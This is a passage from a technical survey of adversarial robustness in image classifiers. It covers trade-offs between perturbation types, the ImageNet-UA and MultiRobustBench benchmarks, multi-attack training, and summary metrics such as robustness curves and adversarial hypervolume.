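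The theorem does not cover deep networks, so Rowe and colleagues tested some. They trained one CIFAR-10 network on the more harmful of an ℓ∞ and a spatial perturbation for each image. They trained a second on a random choice of ℓ∞, spatial and combined perturbations. The networks had almost the same union accuracy, 49.86% and 49.17%. Against the combined attack, the first network's accuracy fell to 14.25% and the second's to 35.33%. An evaluator who reported only union accuracy would have missed this difference and ranked the first network slightly higher.

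### Guarantees for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ cover the norms between them

Croce and Hein's main result is more encouraging. Suppose a classifier provably keeps its answer for every perturbation up to ε₁ in ℓ1 and every perturbation up to ε∞ in ℓ∞, and neither ball contains the other. Then it also keeps its answer for every ℓp perturbation, with p between 1 and infinity, that is shorter than

(ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p)

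With the CIFAR-10 budgets of 2 for ℓ1 and 2/255 for ℓ∞, this guarantees robustness to perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to about 0.037. The shortest perturbation that exceeds both budgets changes one value by just over 2/255 and all the others by less than 0.001. The guarantee shrinks as images get larger, because the attacker can spread the change over more values.

A much better bound holds if the classifier's scores are affine, meaning a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant:

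ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − a + a^q)^(1/q)

Here q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, and a is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. If that ratio is a whole number, the ℓ2 bound is √(ε₁ × ε∞), which gives 0.125 for the same budgets. This is more than three times the general bound and does not depend on the size of the image.

An affine classifier separates two classes with a flat boundary. If that boundary cuts neither the cube nor the diamond, it cannot cut their convex hull, which is the shape inside a film stretched tightly around both. The guarantee therefore extends to the whole hull. One of the shortest ways to reach the edge of the hull is to change 255 values by 2/255 each, which uses up both budgets exactly.

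Networks built from ReLUs, common units that output zero for negative inputs, are piecewise affine. The better bound holds only within the piece around the image, so Croce and Hein trained networks to make these pieces larger. Their CIFAR-10 network provably classified at least 35.4% of 1,000 test images correctly under any perturbation within 2 in ℓ1, 0.1 in ℓ2 or 2/255 in ℓ∞. Its clean accuracy was only 53.0%, and attacks reduced this to 36.2%, close to the proven bound. A network adversarially trained on all three norms had 64.6% clean accuracy and kept 42.9% under attack, but the verification methods could not prove it robust on any image.

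These budgets are also much smaller than usual. By the affine formula, guaranteeing robustness at radius 0.5 in ℓ2 when the ℓ∞ guarantee is 8/255 would require an ℓ1 guarantee of about 8. The result does not conflict with Tramèr and Boneh's theorem, since it assumes guarantees in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ that no classifier could have in their setting. A model that has only withstood ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks still needs ℓ2 tests, because withstanding an attack does not prove that the model is robust to every perturbation in the ball.

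### Pixel changes against rotations and shifts

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar conflict between ℓ∞ perturbations and small rotations or shifts. A classifier can resist shifts by ignoring every position that x₀ can reach, but it then depends on the weak features, which an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse. If it relies on x₀ instead, a shift can hide x₀ among the weak features. For N positions, the average error is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks like 1/√N. With 49 positions, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features, one classifier can keep its error below 10% under ℓ∞ and another can do so under shifts, but they estimate numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

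Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021), in *Can we have it all?*, study random rotations and shifts, which nobody has chosen to cause a failure. In their artificial images, a rotation leaves the centre pixel in place and moves a faint pattern in the other pixels. The centre pixel matches the label with probability p. If the accuracy on randomly rotated images is at least s, they prove that

accuracy under ℓ∞ attack ≤ 1 − s × (1 − p)/p

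The limit on accuracy under attack depends on p. If s is 97%, the limit is about 35% for p = 0.6 and 89% for p = 0.9. A classifier that reads only the centre pixel has accuracy p in both tests, because rotation does not move that pixel and the ℓ∞ budget, at most 4/√d in the supplement, is too small to flip it in a large image. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of accuracy cannot both be high, but their formula allows it when p is close to 1.

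Their experiments do show a trade-off on real images. Networks trained with larger random rotations became less robust to ℓ∞ attacks, and the predictions of networks trained on larger ℓ∞ perturbations changed more often when the image was rotated. Training for one and then the other did not help, because the networks lost the robustness they gained first. Applying both perturbations to each training image and gradually making them harder gave a better balance.

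*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) connects the problem to network design with a theorem about two grey images, one with a white dot and the other with a black dot. A linear classifier that gives the same answer wherever the dot is can use only the overall brightness. An attacker can fool it by slightly darkening or brightening every pixel, which takes an ℓ2 length of 1/√d for d pixels, or about 0.03 for a 32 × 32 image. Fooling a linear classifier that uses the dot's position can require a length of 1, enough to erase the dot. On MNIST and a similar collection of clothing pictures, Singla and colleagues found that networks with less built-in shift invariance were more robust. They found the same pattern among larger networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but those networks also differ in many other ways.

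The conflict applies to only some spatial changes. In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) trained networks on pixel perturbations of increasing strength and tested them on two spatial attacks. Robustness to rotations and shifts tended to fall, while robustness to small local distortions rose steadily on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and another set of photographs. A single "spatial" score would average these opposite trends. Spatial robustness also need not reduce clean accuracy. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019) found that training on worst-case spatial changes improved clean accuracy on photographs of house numbers.

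### How much of this applies to real images

Tramèr and Boneh caution that their distributions are much simpler than real data. An important difference is that an ℓ∞ perturbation of an input labeled +1 can produce the same result as an ℓ1 perturbation of an input labeled −1, so the perturbed input has no single correct label. Testers normally choose budgets that they believe are too small to cause this, although studies with human observers cast doubt on that belief in some cases.

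If the classes are far enough apart, a classifier can be robust to perturbations in every norm. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) proves this for a classifier that gives each image the label of the closest training image in ℓ2 distance. If images of different classes are always at least D apart, no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than D/2 can bring a training image closer to the wrong class. For CIFAR-10, a D of about 3.5 would cover both 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. The guarantee holds for new images only as the number of training images goes to infinity, because it requires a nearly identical training image of the right class. Since a robust classifier exists for such data, any trade-off would come from limited data or the training method.

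Tramèr and Boneh's experiments indicate the size of the trade-off. They trained separate networks for each perturbation type and joint networks for two types. If there were no trade-off and a joint network's failures on the two types overlapped completely, its union accuracy could match the lower of the two separate networks' scores. The table compares this ideal with the union accuracy of the joint networks they trained on the worse perturbation for each image.

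| Data and perturbation types | Ideal union accuracy | Measured union accuracy | Accuracy under affine attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and spatial | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and spatial | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |

The joint networks lose five to eight points of accuracy, far less than the theorems would allow. Mixing ℓ∞ with ℓ1 lowers accuracy by another 3.1 points, and mixing ℓ∞ with spatial changes lowers it by 9.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.2 on MNIST. This fits the theory for linear classifiers, in which only spatial mixtures are stronger than the union. The worst result was for ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 together on MNIST, where the joint network reached 52.4% against an ideal of 71.8%, and gradient masking caused part of that gap.

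Some of the loss is avoidable. The joint CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy in training, so the same network can fit both perturbation types on images it has seen, and the difficulty is generalising to new ones. Tramèr and Boneh also describe a simple way to improve the average accuracy over ℓ∞ and spatial attacks. Their rotated and shifted images have black pixels at the edges, so a program could send images with these pixels to the network trained on spatial changes and all others to the network trained on ℓ∞. This would average about 77%, compared with 73.0% for the better joint network. Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, study the general problem of recognising the perturbation type, and prove for a toy task that different types produce distinguishable inputs. This approach would fail in Tramèr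 and Boneh's ℓ∞ and ℓ1 setting, because the two attacks there produce identical distributions from opposite classes.

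## Experiments that test models on perturbations they were not trained on

The theorems about conflicting perturbation types concern simple artificial data, so researchers have to measure how well a real model's robustness extends to perturbations it was not trained on. The basic experiment is to train a model on one perturbation type and test it on others, which researchers call unforeseen perturbations.

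The resulting accuracy is hard to interpret without comparing it with other models' accuracy. Suppose that under an elastic attack, which warps the image, a model trained on ℓ∞ perturbations classifies 30% of images correctly and an ordinary model classifies 5% correctly. If a model trained on elastic attacks gets 35%, ℓ∞ training provides most of the protection that elastic training would have given. If the elastic-trained model gets 80%, ℓ∞ training provides only a third of that protection.

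*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of spam filters for text messages, compares a classifier trained on an attack that inserts extra characters with one trained on the full set of attacks. On five other attacks of the same class as the insertion attack, the first classifier was at most 2.3 points behind the second. The gap was 4.0 points for an attack that reorders characters and 19.8 points for homoglyphs, which replace letters with symbols that look the same but have a different code. Testing only on the five similar attacks would have made robustness appear to transfer almost perfectly.

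### Transfer between five perturbation types

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a large-scale version of the experiment on images in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They used a 100-class subset of ImageNet and five perturbation types: ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1, elastic and JPEG. Their JPEG attack changes the numbers that the JPEG format uses to store an image, within an ℓ∞ limit on those numbers, and converts the result back into pixels. Six or seven strengths per type gave 32 attacks. They trained networks of the same design on each type at a range of strengths, tested every network against every attack, and put the accuracies in a grid.

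Robustness to elastic attacks transferred poorly. Training on strong elastic attacks generally raised accuracy against them but lowered it against all the other types. A test at a single strength could not have shown this, because a low score on another type might only mean that the tester chose a high strength for it. Kang and colleagues did not know how to equate an elastic strength with an ℓ2 strength, so they drew only conclusions that hold however the strengths are matched. A drop in accuracy at every strength of the other types supports such a conclusion.

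Training on ℓ2 gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks than training on ℓ∞ did, but higher accuracy against all the other types. This held at every strength for which ℓ∞ training was useful. Kang and colleagues took this as some evidence that ℓ2 is better to train on, although most published defences use ℓ∞.

The search used more steps in testing than in training, with 50 instead of 10 for most types and 100 instead of 30 for elastic attacks. The researchers were still not confident that 100 steps were enough to find the worst elastic distortion, so the elastic accuracies may be too high.

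### The first version of ImageNet-UA

ImageNet-UA turned this kind of experiment into a benchmark. Its first version added fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped, wavy texture) to the five types above. These are attacks, unlike the weather effects in ImageNet-C, because the search adjusts the fog or the snowflakes until the model fails.

For each attack, the benchmark compares the tested model with models trained on that attack:

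UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies over the chosen strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies that training on the attack achieved at those strengths)

UAR stands for "unforeseen attack robustness". A score of 50 means the model is half as accurate under an attack as models trained against that attack. The overall score, mUAR, averages UAR over six attacks and excludes ℓ∞ and ℓ2, the two types that defenders most often train on.

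The researchers also used trained models to calibrate the attack strengths. For CIFAR-10, they began with a very weak version of each attack and doubled its strength until a model trained on that attack fell below 40% accuracy. As a result, a strong fog attack and a strong elastic attack are about equally hard for models trained on them.

Increasing the ℓ∞ training budget from 8/255 to 16/255 raised the UAR for ℓ∞ attacks from 82.6 to 89.1 but lowered mUAR from 42.2 to 37.5. A developer who looked only at the ℓ∞ score would have chosen the model that was worse on the six other attacks.

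The best ℓ2-trained model had an mUAR of 50.7, compared with 14.0 for an undefended one. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice the computation and reached 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits rather than on attacks, raised the mUAR of one network from 13.2 to 23.2 and slightly improved its clean accuracy.

### The revised ImageNet-UA

A larger team rewrote the benchmark in 2023. The new version is described by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, which keeps the date of the original paper, and also appeared as *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2023). It has 19 attacks, of which eight form the core test:

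- Wood overlays a pattern of rings like wood grain.
- Glitch greys the picture, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colours within each bar.
- JPEG changes the stored values of the compressed image.
- Gabor covers parts of the picture with wavy noise.
- Kaleidoscope overlays coloured polygons.
- Pixel makes parts of the picture blocky.
- Elastic warps the picture.
- Snow adds snowflakes and adjusts the intensity of each one.

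All eight core attacks use the same search method, PGD, but apply it to the settings of the effect (such as the brightness of each snowflake) instead of directly to the pixels. Defenders are not allowed to train on these eight attacks, but they may use the other eleven to tune their methods.

The score also changed to UA2, the model's average accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength, with separate versions for low and high strength. Unlike mUAR, UA2 is not divided by the accuracy of a model trained on the attack, so a UA2 of 13.9 and an mUAR of 50.7 are on different scales. *Position* (2024), a paper on resilience to adversarial examples, notes that the tests were restricted to eight attacks at three strengths to make testing on ImageNet practical.

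The table gives some of the results as percentages. The last column is the average over the seven core attacks other than JPEG, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Clean | ℓ∞ at 4/255 (PGD) | UA2 | JPEG | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ∞ | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ℓ2 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 13.9 | 39.7 | 10.2 |
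| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 21.9 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on ℓ∞ | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 39.0 | 20.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.3 | 29.6 |

Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as the stronger baseline because its UA2 is 13.9, against 10.0 for ℓ∞ training. However, the whole difference between these two models comes from the JPEG attack, and ℓ∞ training is marginally ahead on the other seven attacks. The advantage also disappears on CIFAR-10 when the networks train on a large set of generated images, where ℓ2 training scores 51.2 and ℓ∞ training 51.5. These results weaken the case for ℓ2 training, although Kang and colleagues' earlier finding of an advantage at many strengths still supports it.

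ConvNeXt-V2-large, a more modern network with no adversarial training, fails completely under ℓ∞ attacks, but its UA2 is almost twice that of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that a model can have some unforeseen robustness without being robust in any ℓp norm. Among adversarially trained models, unforeseen robustness and ℓp robustness are correlated.

DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled images, has the highest score, but the attacks may have been too weak to find many of its failures. Its accuracy under PGD fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% as the ℓ∞ budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255, although a budget four times as large should expose many more failures. Two of AutoAttack's component attacks together reduced its accuracy to 0% at every budget. The same two attacks lowered the accuracy of the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255. All eight core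 attacks rely on PGD, so DINOv2's UA2 of 27.7 could also be far too high.

Results on the benchmark also depend heavily on whether the settings for the eight effects are random or optimised. With random settings, the ordinary ResNet-50 got 55.2% of images right and the ℓ2-trained one 43.2%. With optimised settings, the order reversed, and the figures were 1.6% and 13.9%. Part of the ordinary model's lead under random settings comes from its higher clean accuracy. Random settings lowered its accuracy by 20.9 points from the clean figure, compared with 12.9 points for the ℓ2-trained model.

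Several training methods raised UA2 further. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training combined with PixMix, which blends training pictures with abstract patterns, scored 45.1, compared with 37.3 for ℓ∞ training alone. Meta Noise Generation, which learns what noise to add during training to help the network resist perturbations in several norms, scored 51.1, compared with 39.8 for the ℓ∞-trained network in the same comparison.

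On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best result came from training on perceptually bounded perturbations with a penalty on large changes in the network's internal features. The penalty raised the score from 26.2 to 29.5 but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 69.4%. *Position* describes the same trade-off in earlier work on such penalties. It adds that when a defence is known to resist one type of perturbation, researchers still have little understanding of which other types it will resist.

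### MultiRobustBench

MultiRobustBench tests models on nine perturbation types: ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞, colour shifts, small movements of individual pixels (the StAdv attack), elastic distortion, two versions of the JPEG attack, and changes bounded by LPIPS, a perceptual similarity score. Testing its 16 defended CIFAR-10 models at all 20 strengths of each type takes 2,880 evaluations.

Dai and colleagues sort such tests by how many of the attacks the defender knows in advance. With full knowledge, the defender trains on exactly the attacks the tester will use. With partial knowledge, the defender knows some of them, and with no knowledge, the defender knows none. No model on the leaderboard trained on all the tested attacks, so every result is for partial or no knowledge.

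The main metric is the competitiveness ratio. For one attack, meaning one type at one strength, it is

100 × (the model's accuracy under the attack) / (the best accuracy any model could reach under the attack)

Nobody knows the best possible accuracy, so Dai and colleagues use as a reference the accuracy of a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, trained on the attack in question and averaged over three training runs. A larger network can beat this reference and score above 100. The benchmark reports the average ratio across all attacks and the lowest single ratio.

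An invented example with three attacks shows the calculation:

| Attack | Model's accuracy | Reference accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 48% | 50% | 96 |
| ℓ2 | 56% | 70% | 80 |
| Elastic | 12% | 60% | 20 |

The average ratio is (96 + 80 + 20) / 3 = 65.3, and the worst-case ratio is 20. The model is less accurate under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2, but its ℓ∞ ratio is higher because the ℓ∞ attack is also harder for the reference model.

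The model with the highest average ratio on the leaderboard, 67.76, was trained with Meta Noise Generation and extra data on ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 perturbations, and has 88.87% clean accuracy. The model with the highest worst-case ratio, 3.30, was trained on LPIPS-bounded perturbations with a penalty on changes in its internal features, and has 72.47% clean accuracy. The three models with the best worst-case ratios have the lowest clean accuracies of all 16.

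A worst-case ratio of 3.30 means that the model's accuracy under some attack was at most 3.3%, since no reference accuracy can exceed 100%. A classifier that always predicts "truck" would get 10% under every attack, because a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images are trucks. In worst-case accuracy, all 16 defences therefore do worse than guessing, although they are far more useful on ordinary images.

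The worst-case ratio uses the same type and strength for every image, so it can miss weaknesses that would lower union robust accuracy.

#### Which types are hardest

Elastic distortion and StAdv were generally the hardest types. The best ratio any model achieved, averaged over the 20 strengths, was 38.48 for elastic attacks and 50.35 for StAdv. The models with those ratios rank seventh and sixth overall, so the leaders in the main table are not the best choice against an attacker who moves pixels. None of the 16 models had trained on either type, and the low ratios show that robustness to other types transfers poorly to these two. Kang and colleagues' result was about transfer in the opposite direction, from elastic attacks to other types.

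Dai and colleagues also varied how they trained models on LPIPS-bounded perturbations. As training went on, the average ratio generally rose while the worst-case ratio fell because of elastic attacks. Adding a million synthetic images improved the average but made little difference to the worst case. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 generally did better than the larger ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, although studies of a single ℓp norm had found that larger models do better. To save time, these experiments used weaker ℓp attacks than the leaderboard, so their average ratios, which reached 69.14, are not comparable with the record of 67.76.

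#### The stability constant

The second metric, the stability constant, measures how sharply accuracy changes between attacks of similar difficulty. An attack's difficulty is the error rate of the reference model trained on it. The calculation takes each attack that the defender trained on, pairs it with every tested attack whose difficulty is within three percentage points, and finds the largest value of

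(difference in the model's accuracy) / (difference in difficulty)

Suppose a model trained on ℓ2 perturbations of length 0.50 has 70% accuracy on them and 69% at length 0.51. If the reference error rises from 30.0% to 30.5% between the two lengths, the ratio for this pair is 1 / 0.5 = 2. A colour attack with a reference error of 30.1% might reduce the model's accuracy to 50%, for a ratio of 20 / 0.1 = 200. The stability constant is then 200, and lower values are better.

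The stability constant is a reasonable idea, but it becomes erratic when the difference in difficulty it divides by is very small. The model with the best average ratio has a stability constant of 1,901. Accuracies cannot differ by more than 100 points, so the two attacks that produced this value must differ in difficulty by less than 0.053 points, or about five images in a test set of 10,000. Retraining the reference models could easily shift their error rates by more than that. Requiring a minimum difference in difficulty, or averaging over many pairs of attacks, would make the metric more reliable.

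### Tests with 23 and 21 attacks

More recent studies have used more attacks and datasets. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted 40 pretrained image models to six small datasets, including pictures of flowers, cars and land seen from satellites. It tried two training objectives and three ways of updating the models, for a total of 1,440 combinations. All the training used ℓ∞ perturbations of 4/255.

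The study's 23 perturbations consist of 11 corruptions, such as snow, blur and pixelation, and AutoAttack's four attacks in each of three norms. Those 12 attacks represent only three perturbation types, none of which covers colour changes or optimised warping. The study reports results separately for clean images, ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and corruptions. The models were trained on ℓ∞, so only ℓ2, ℓ1 and corruptions test unforeseen robustness.

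The best combination, which used a convolutional network pretrained on a large labelled collection, had an average accuracy of 66% over the five conditions and six datasets. On two of the datasets, the best models had more than 80% accuracy in every condition, so robustness can transfer well between these perturbation types when the task is easy enough.

The study also measured whether models that rank high in one condition rank high in the others. The average rank correlation was 0.795, where identical rankings would give 1. It was 0.850 among large models and 0.611 among small ones, so a small model's rank on one perturbation type is a less reliable guide to its rank on others. But the average uses the absolute values of the correlations, so exactly opposite rankings would also give 1, and a high value could in principle hide the kind of conflict that Tramèr and Boneh's theorem describes.

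Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, trained on many perturbation types at once. They used 21 attacks: 17 from the revised ImageNet-UA, one perceptually bounded attack, and the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. They first took a CIFAR-10 network already trained on ℓ∞, trained it briefly on one attack after another, and recorded how each round changed its accuracy against the others.

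Training on an ℓp attack improved robustness to most other kinds of attack, but training on most other kinds reduced ℓp robustness. The sum of all the changes was slightly negative, so training on the attacks one after another reduced robustness overall. Each round started from the previous round's network, so the order of the attacks may have affected these results.

Mixing the attacks during training worked much better. The table shows CIFAR-10 results in percentages. The average gives the three ℓp attacks, as a group, the same weight as the other 18 attacks combined.

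| Training | Clean | Average robust accuracy | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 82.9 | 33.5 | none added |
| One attack per step, chosen at random | 84.6 | 51.4 | 2,387 |
| One attack per step, chosen by estimated benefit | 85.3 | 51.8 | 2,408 |
| All 21 attacks at every step, conflicts reduced | 84.4 | 52.1 | 47,824 |

The times are averages over three datasets. The second-to-last row shows the method that Wang and colleagues propose, which estimates how much training on each attack has recently helped against that attack and the others, and chooses the more useful attacks more often. It beats random choice by 0.4 points, about as much as results vary between repeated runs. Running every attack at every step takes about 20 times as long and gains another 0.3 points. Most of the improvement therefore comes from including all the types rather than from how they are chosen.

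These accuracies do not measure unforeseen robustness, because the networks were trained on all the attacks in the test. Wang and colleagues came closer in a further experiment, where they added the 18 non-ℓp attacks to the training in six groups and tested on all of them each time. Robustness to two of the groups improved clearly only once the training included them. Adding edge, fog and texture attacks slightly reduced robustness to two other groups. The overall average rose steadily as the training covered more types, while ℓp robustness declined slightly.

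### Making strengths comparable across types

All these comparisons depend on how strong each attack is. In the revised ImageNet-UA, the medium strength is 0.05 for Wood, which limits a setting of the ring pattern, and 15 for Snow, which limits the total change in the snowflakes. Because these limits apply to different quantities, readers cannot tell from the numbers alone which attack is harder.

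Kang and colleagues proposed two rules for choosing a range of attack strengths. At the weakest setting, a model trained on the attack should be nearly as accurate as an ordinary model on clean images. At the strongest setting, the attack should greatly reduce accuracy even for models trained on it, or change the images enough to confuse people. To show why this matters, they chose mismatched ranges from their own results, which made ℓ1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they had in the full grid.

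These rules match the ends of the range but not the steps between them. One attack may reduce accuracy most between the first and second strengths, and another between the fifth and sixth. An average over strengths then weights easy and hard settings differently for each attack type. The competitiveness ratio partly corrects for this by dividing by the reference accuracy at each strength.

The correction has a drawback because it uses a separate reference model for each attack, while a defender has to deploy one model for all strengths. A model trained for large perturbations usually loses accuracy on small ones, so even a defender who knew the perturbation type in advance might not reach a ratio of 100 at every strength with a network of the same size.

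Wang and colleagues calibrated their non-ℓp attacks on a single existing model, the ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network. They adjusted the strength of each attack until the network's accuracy was roughly 20% to 60% under most of them. This takes little work and avoids attacks that are too weak or too strong to reveal differences between training methods. But it strengthens the attacks that the network resists, so the network's accuracies after calibration cannot be used to judge which types it was naturally robust to. Starting from a different network would also give different strengths.

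A third approach is to ask people whether they can still recognise the picture, as Kaufmann and colleagues did for their medium strength. Participants chose the right label for 95.4% of clean images, for 90% to 93.4% of attacked images in seven of the eight core attacks, and for 80.2% in the eighth, Glitch. Glitch is therefore harsher by this standard, and some of the models' errors on it may be on pictures that people cannot recognise either.

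Calibration matters most for worst-case scores. If the tester in the invented example above adds a stronger elastic attack, under which the model gets 2% and a reference trained for that strength gets 40%, the new ratio is 5. The average over the four attacks falls from 65.3 to 50.3, and the worst-case ratio falls from 20 to 5, although the model has not changed. Adding an attack cannot raise a worst-case score, and a very strong attack is the most likely to lower it, since accuracy under attack tends towards zero as the budget grows.

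The score of 3.30 on MultiRobustBench therefore depends on the upper limits of its nine strength ranges as well as the quality of the defences. Recalculating the score without the strongest settings would show how much those limits matter. If the score stayed near 3, the models would have a serious weakness even at moderate strengths, whereas a sharp rise would mean that the low score came mainly from perturbations much larger than those the models were trained to resist.

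## Experiments on perturbation budgets, summary scores and attack strength

Dong and colleagues found that the ranking of two defences can reverse when the perturbation budget changes. Their robustness curves don't require choosing a single budget because they use each input's minimal perturbation, the smallest one that makes the model fail, which is 0 if the model already gets the input wrong.

Minimum-norm attacks search directly for the smallest perturbation that makes a model misclassify an input. Several keep a distance limit for each image, which they tighten after the attack succeeds and loosen after it fails.

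Suppose two models classify the same five inputs correctly and have these minimal perturbations:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

At ε = 0.5, model A gets all five inputs right and model B gets three (60%). At ε = 0.7, A gets none right and B still gets 60%. A's robustness curve stays at 100% until it drops to zero at 0.6, while B's falls in five steps and reaches zero at 1.3. A is the better choice against small perturbations and B against large ones, but a test at a single budget would show only one of these results.

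### Scores that summarise the curve

The area under a robustness curve equals the mean minimal perturbation. Each of the five inputs adds a strip to the area that is one fifth high and as long as the input's minimal perturbation. Model A's area is 0.6. Model B's is

0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.8

which is also the mean of 0.2, 0.3, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3. B is therefore ahead on this score, but other reasonable scores put A ahead:

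| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 0.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.7 | 0% | 60% |
| Median minimal perturbation | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Mean minimal perturbation, or full area | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Area up to a budget of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Expected viable performance, 50% threshold | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Expected viable performance, 70% threshold | 0.6 | 0.28 |

Robust accuracy at one budget measures only one point of the curve, so an input that fails just above the budget counts as much as one that never fails. The median doesn't reflect how weak the weakest inputs are. B's median is 1.0 although two of its five inputs fail at 0.3 or less. In the mean, a few very robust inputs can make up for many weak ones. If B's last input had a minimal perturbation of 5.3 instead of 1.3, its mean would double to 1.6, but its robust accuracy would stay the same at every budget below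 1.3.

Computing the area only up to a maximum budget limits the influence of such inputs, but the tester has to choose the maximum. Model A leads for any maximum below about 0.83, and model B leads above that.

McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, set a minimum accuracy instead. They argue that differences below this threshold do not matter, since nobody would use a system that inaccurate. For example, a mail-sorting program that misreads more than 5% of addresses may cost more in errors than it saves in labour. Expected viable performance is the area under the curve up to the point where accuracy first falls below the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, model B's score includes the area up to a budget of 1.0. With a threshold of 70%, it includes only the area up to 0.3, and A scores higher.

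The threshold also changed the result when McCoppin and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 networks trained on ℓ2 perturbations of different sizes. With a threshold of 70%, a network trained at a budget of 0.5 scored higher than networks trained at larger budgets. Training on larger perturbations had improved accuracy mostly where it was already below 70% and lowered it where it was above.

For users with no particular application in mind, they suggest a default threshold based on the number of classes, which is 25% for ten classes but only 1.7% for 1,000. Few people would call a classifier with 2% accuracy viable, and a threshold this low makes the score on ImageNet almost the same as the full area.

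McCoppin and colleagues compare their score with two earlier ones, ARA and ROBY. ARA is the area between the robustness curve and the accuracy of random guessing. With ten classes, it would be 0.54 for model A and 0.67 for model B. ROBY divides the range of budgets over which accuracy stays above a threshold by the range of all plausible budgets. It therefore ignores how far accuracy exceeds the threshold, and it changes with the range the tester considers plausible.

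All the area scores weight every unit of distance equally, which amounts to assuming that an attacker is equally likely to use any perturbation size up to the limit. McCoppin and colleagues' general formula lets the tester use other probabilities, but these would have to come from knowledge of real attackers.

### Adversarial hypervolume

The scores above count right and wrong answers. Adversarial hypervolume, the score in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2024), also takes into account how confident the model is. It uses the margin between the model's probability for the right label and its highest probability for a wrong one. If a model assigns 0.7 to "truck" and 0.2 to "car" for a picture of a truck, the margin is 0.5. A wrong answer has a margin of zero.

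An attack reduces the margin as far as it can at each of ten evenly spaced budgets, and the hypervolume is roughly the average of the remaining margins. This score can distinguish models with nearly the same robust accuracy. Two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design had 76.28% and 76.34% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but hypervolumes of 0.725 and 0.589. The first network stayed more confident in its correct predictions as the perturbations grew.

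However, a model can be more confident without being more robust. When Guo and colleagues removed the synthetic images from their training data, robust accuracy under ℓ∞ attack fell from 54.70% to 40.84%, while the hypervolume rose from 0.462 to 0.563. They attribute this to overconfidence and recommend reporting both robust accuracy and hypervolume. The same conflict appears between published defences, where one network has 72.35% robust accuracy and a hypervolume of 0.429, and another has 61.77% and 0.499.

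Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a constant above 1 pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing any of its answers. Because of how the hypervolume is defined, this can raise it without making the model any harder to fool. The hypervolume is therefore more useful for studying a model's confidence than for ranking defences.

### Why a weak attack produces a high score

Like robust accuracy at a single budget, measured curves and areas are upper bounds, because an attack may miss the smallest perturbation that works.

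In *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2021) divide the gap between true and measured robustness into three parts. The first occurs because testers search a norm ball instead of all the images that look the same to a person. The second occurs because the attack maximises a smooth loss instead of the number of errors. The third occurs because the search may miss the maximum.

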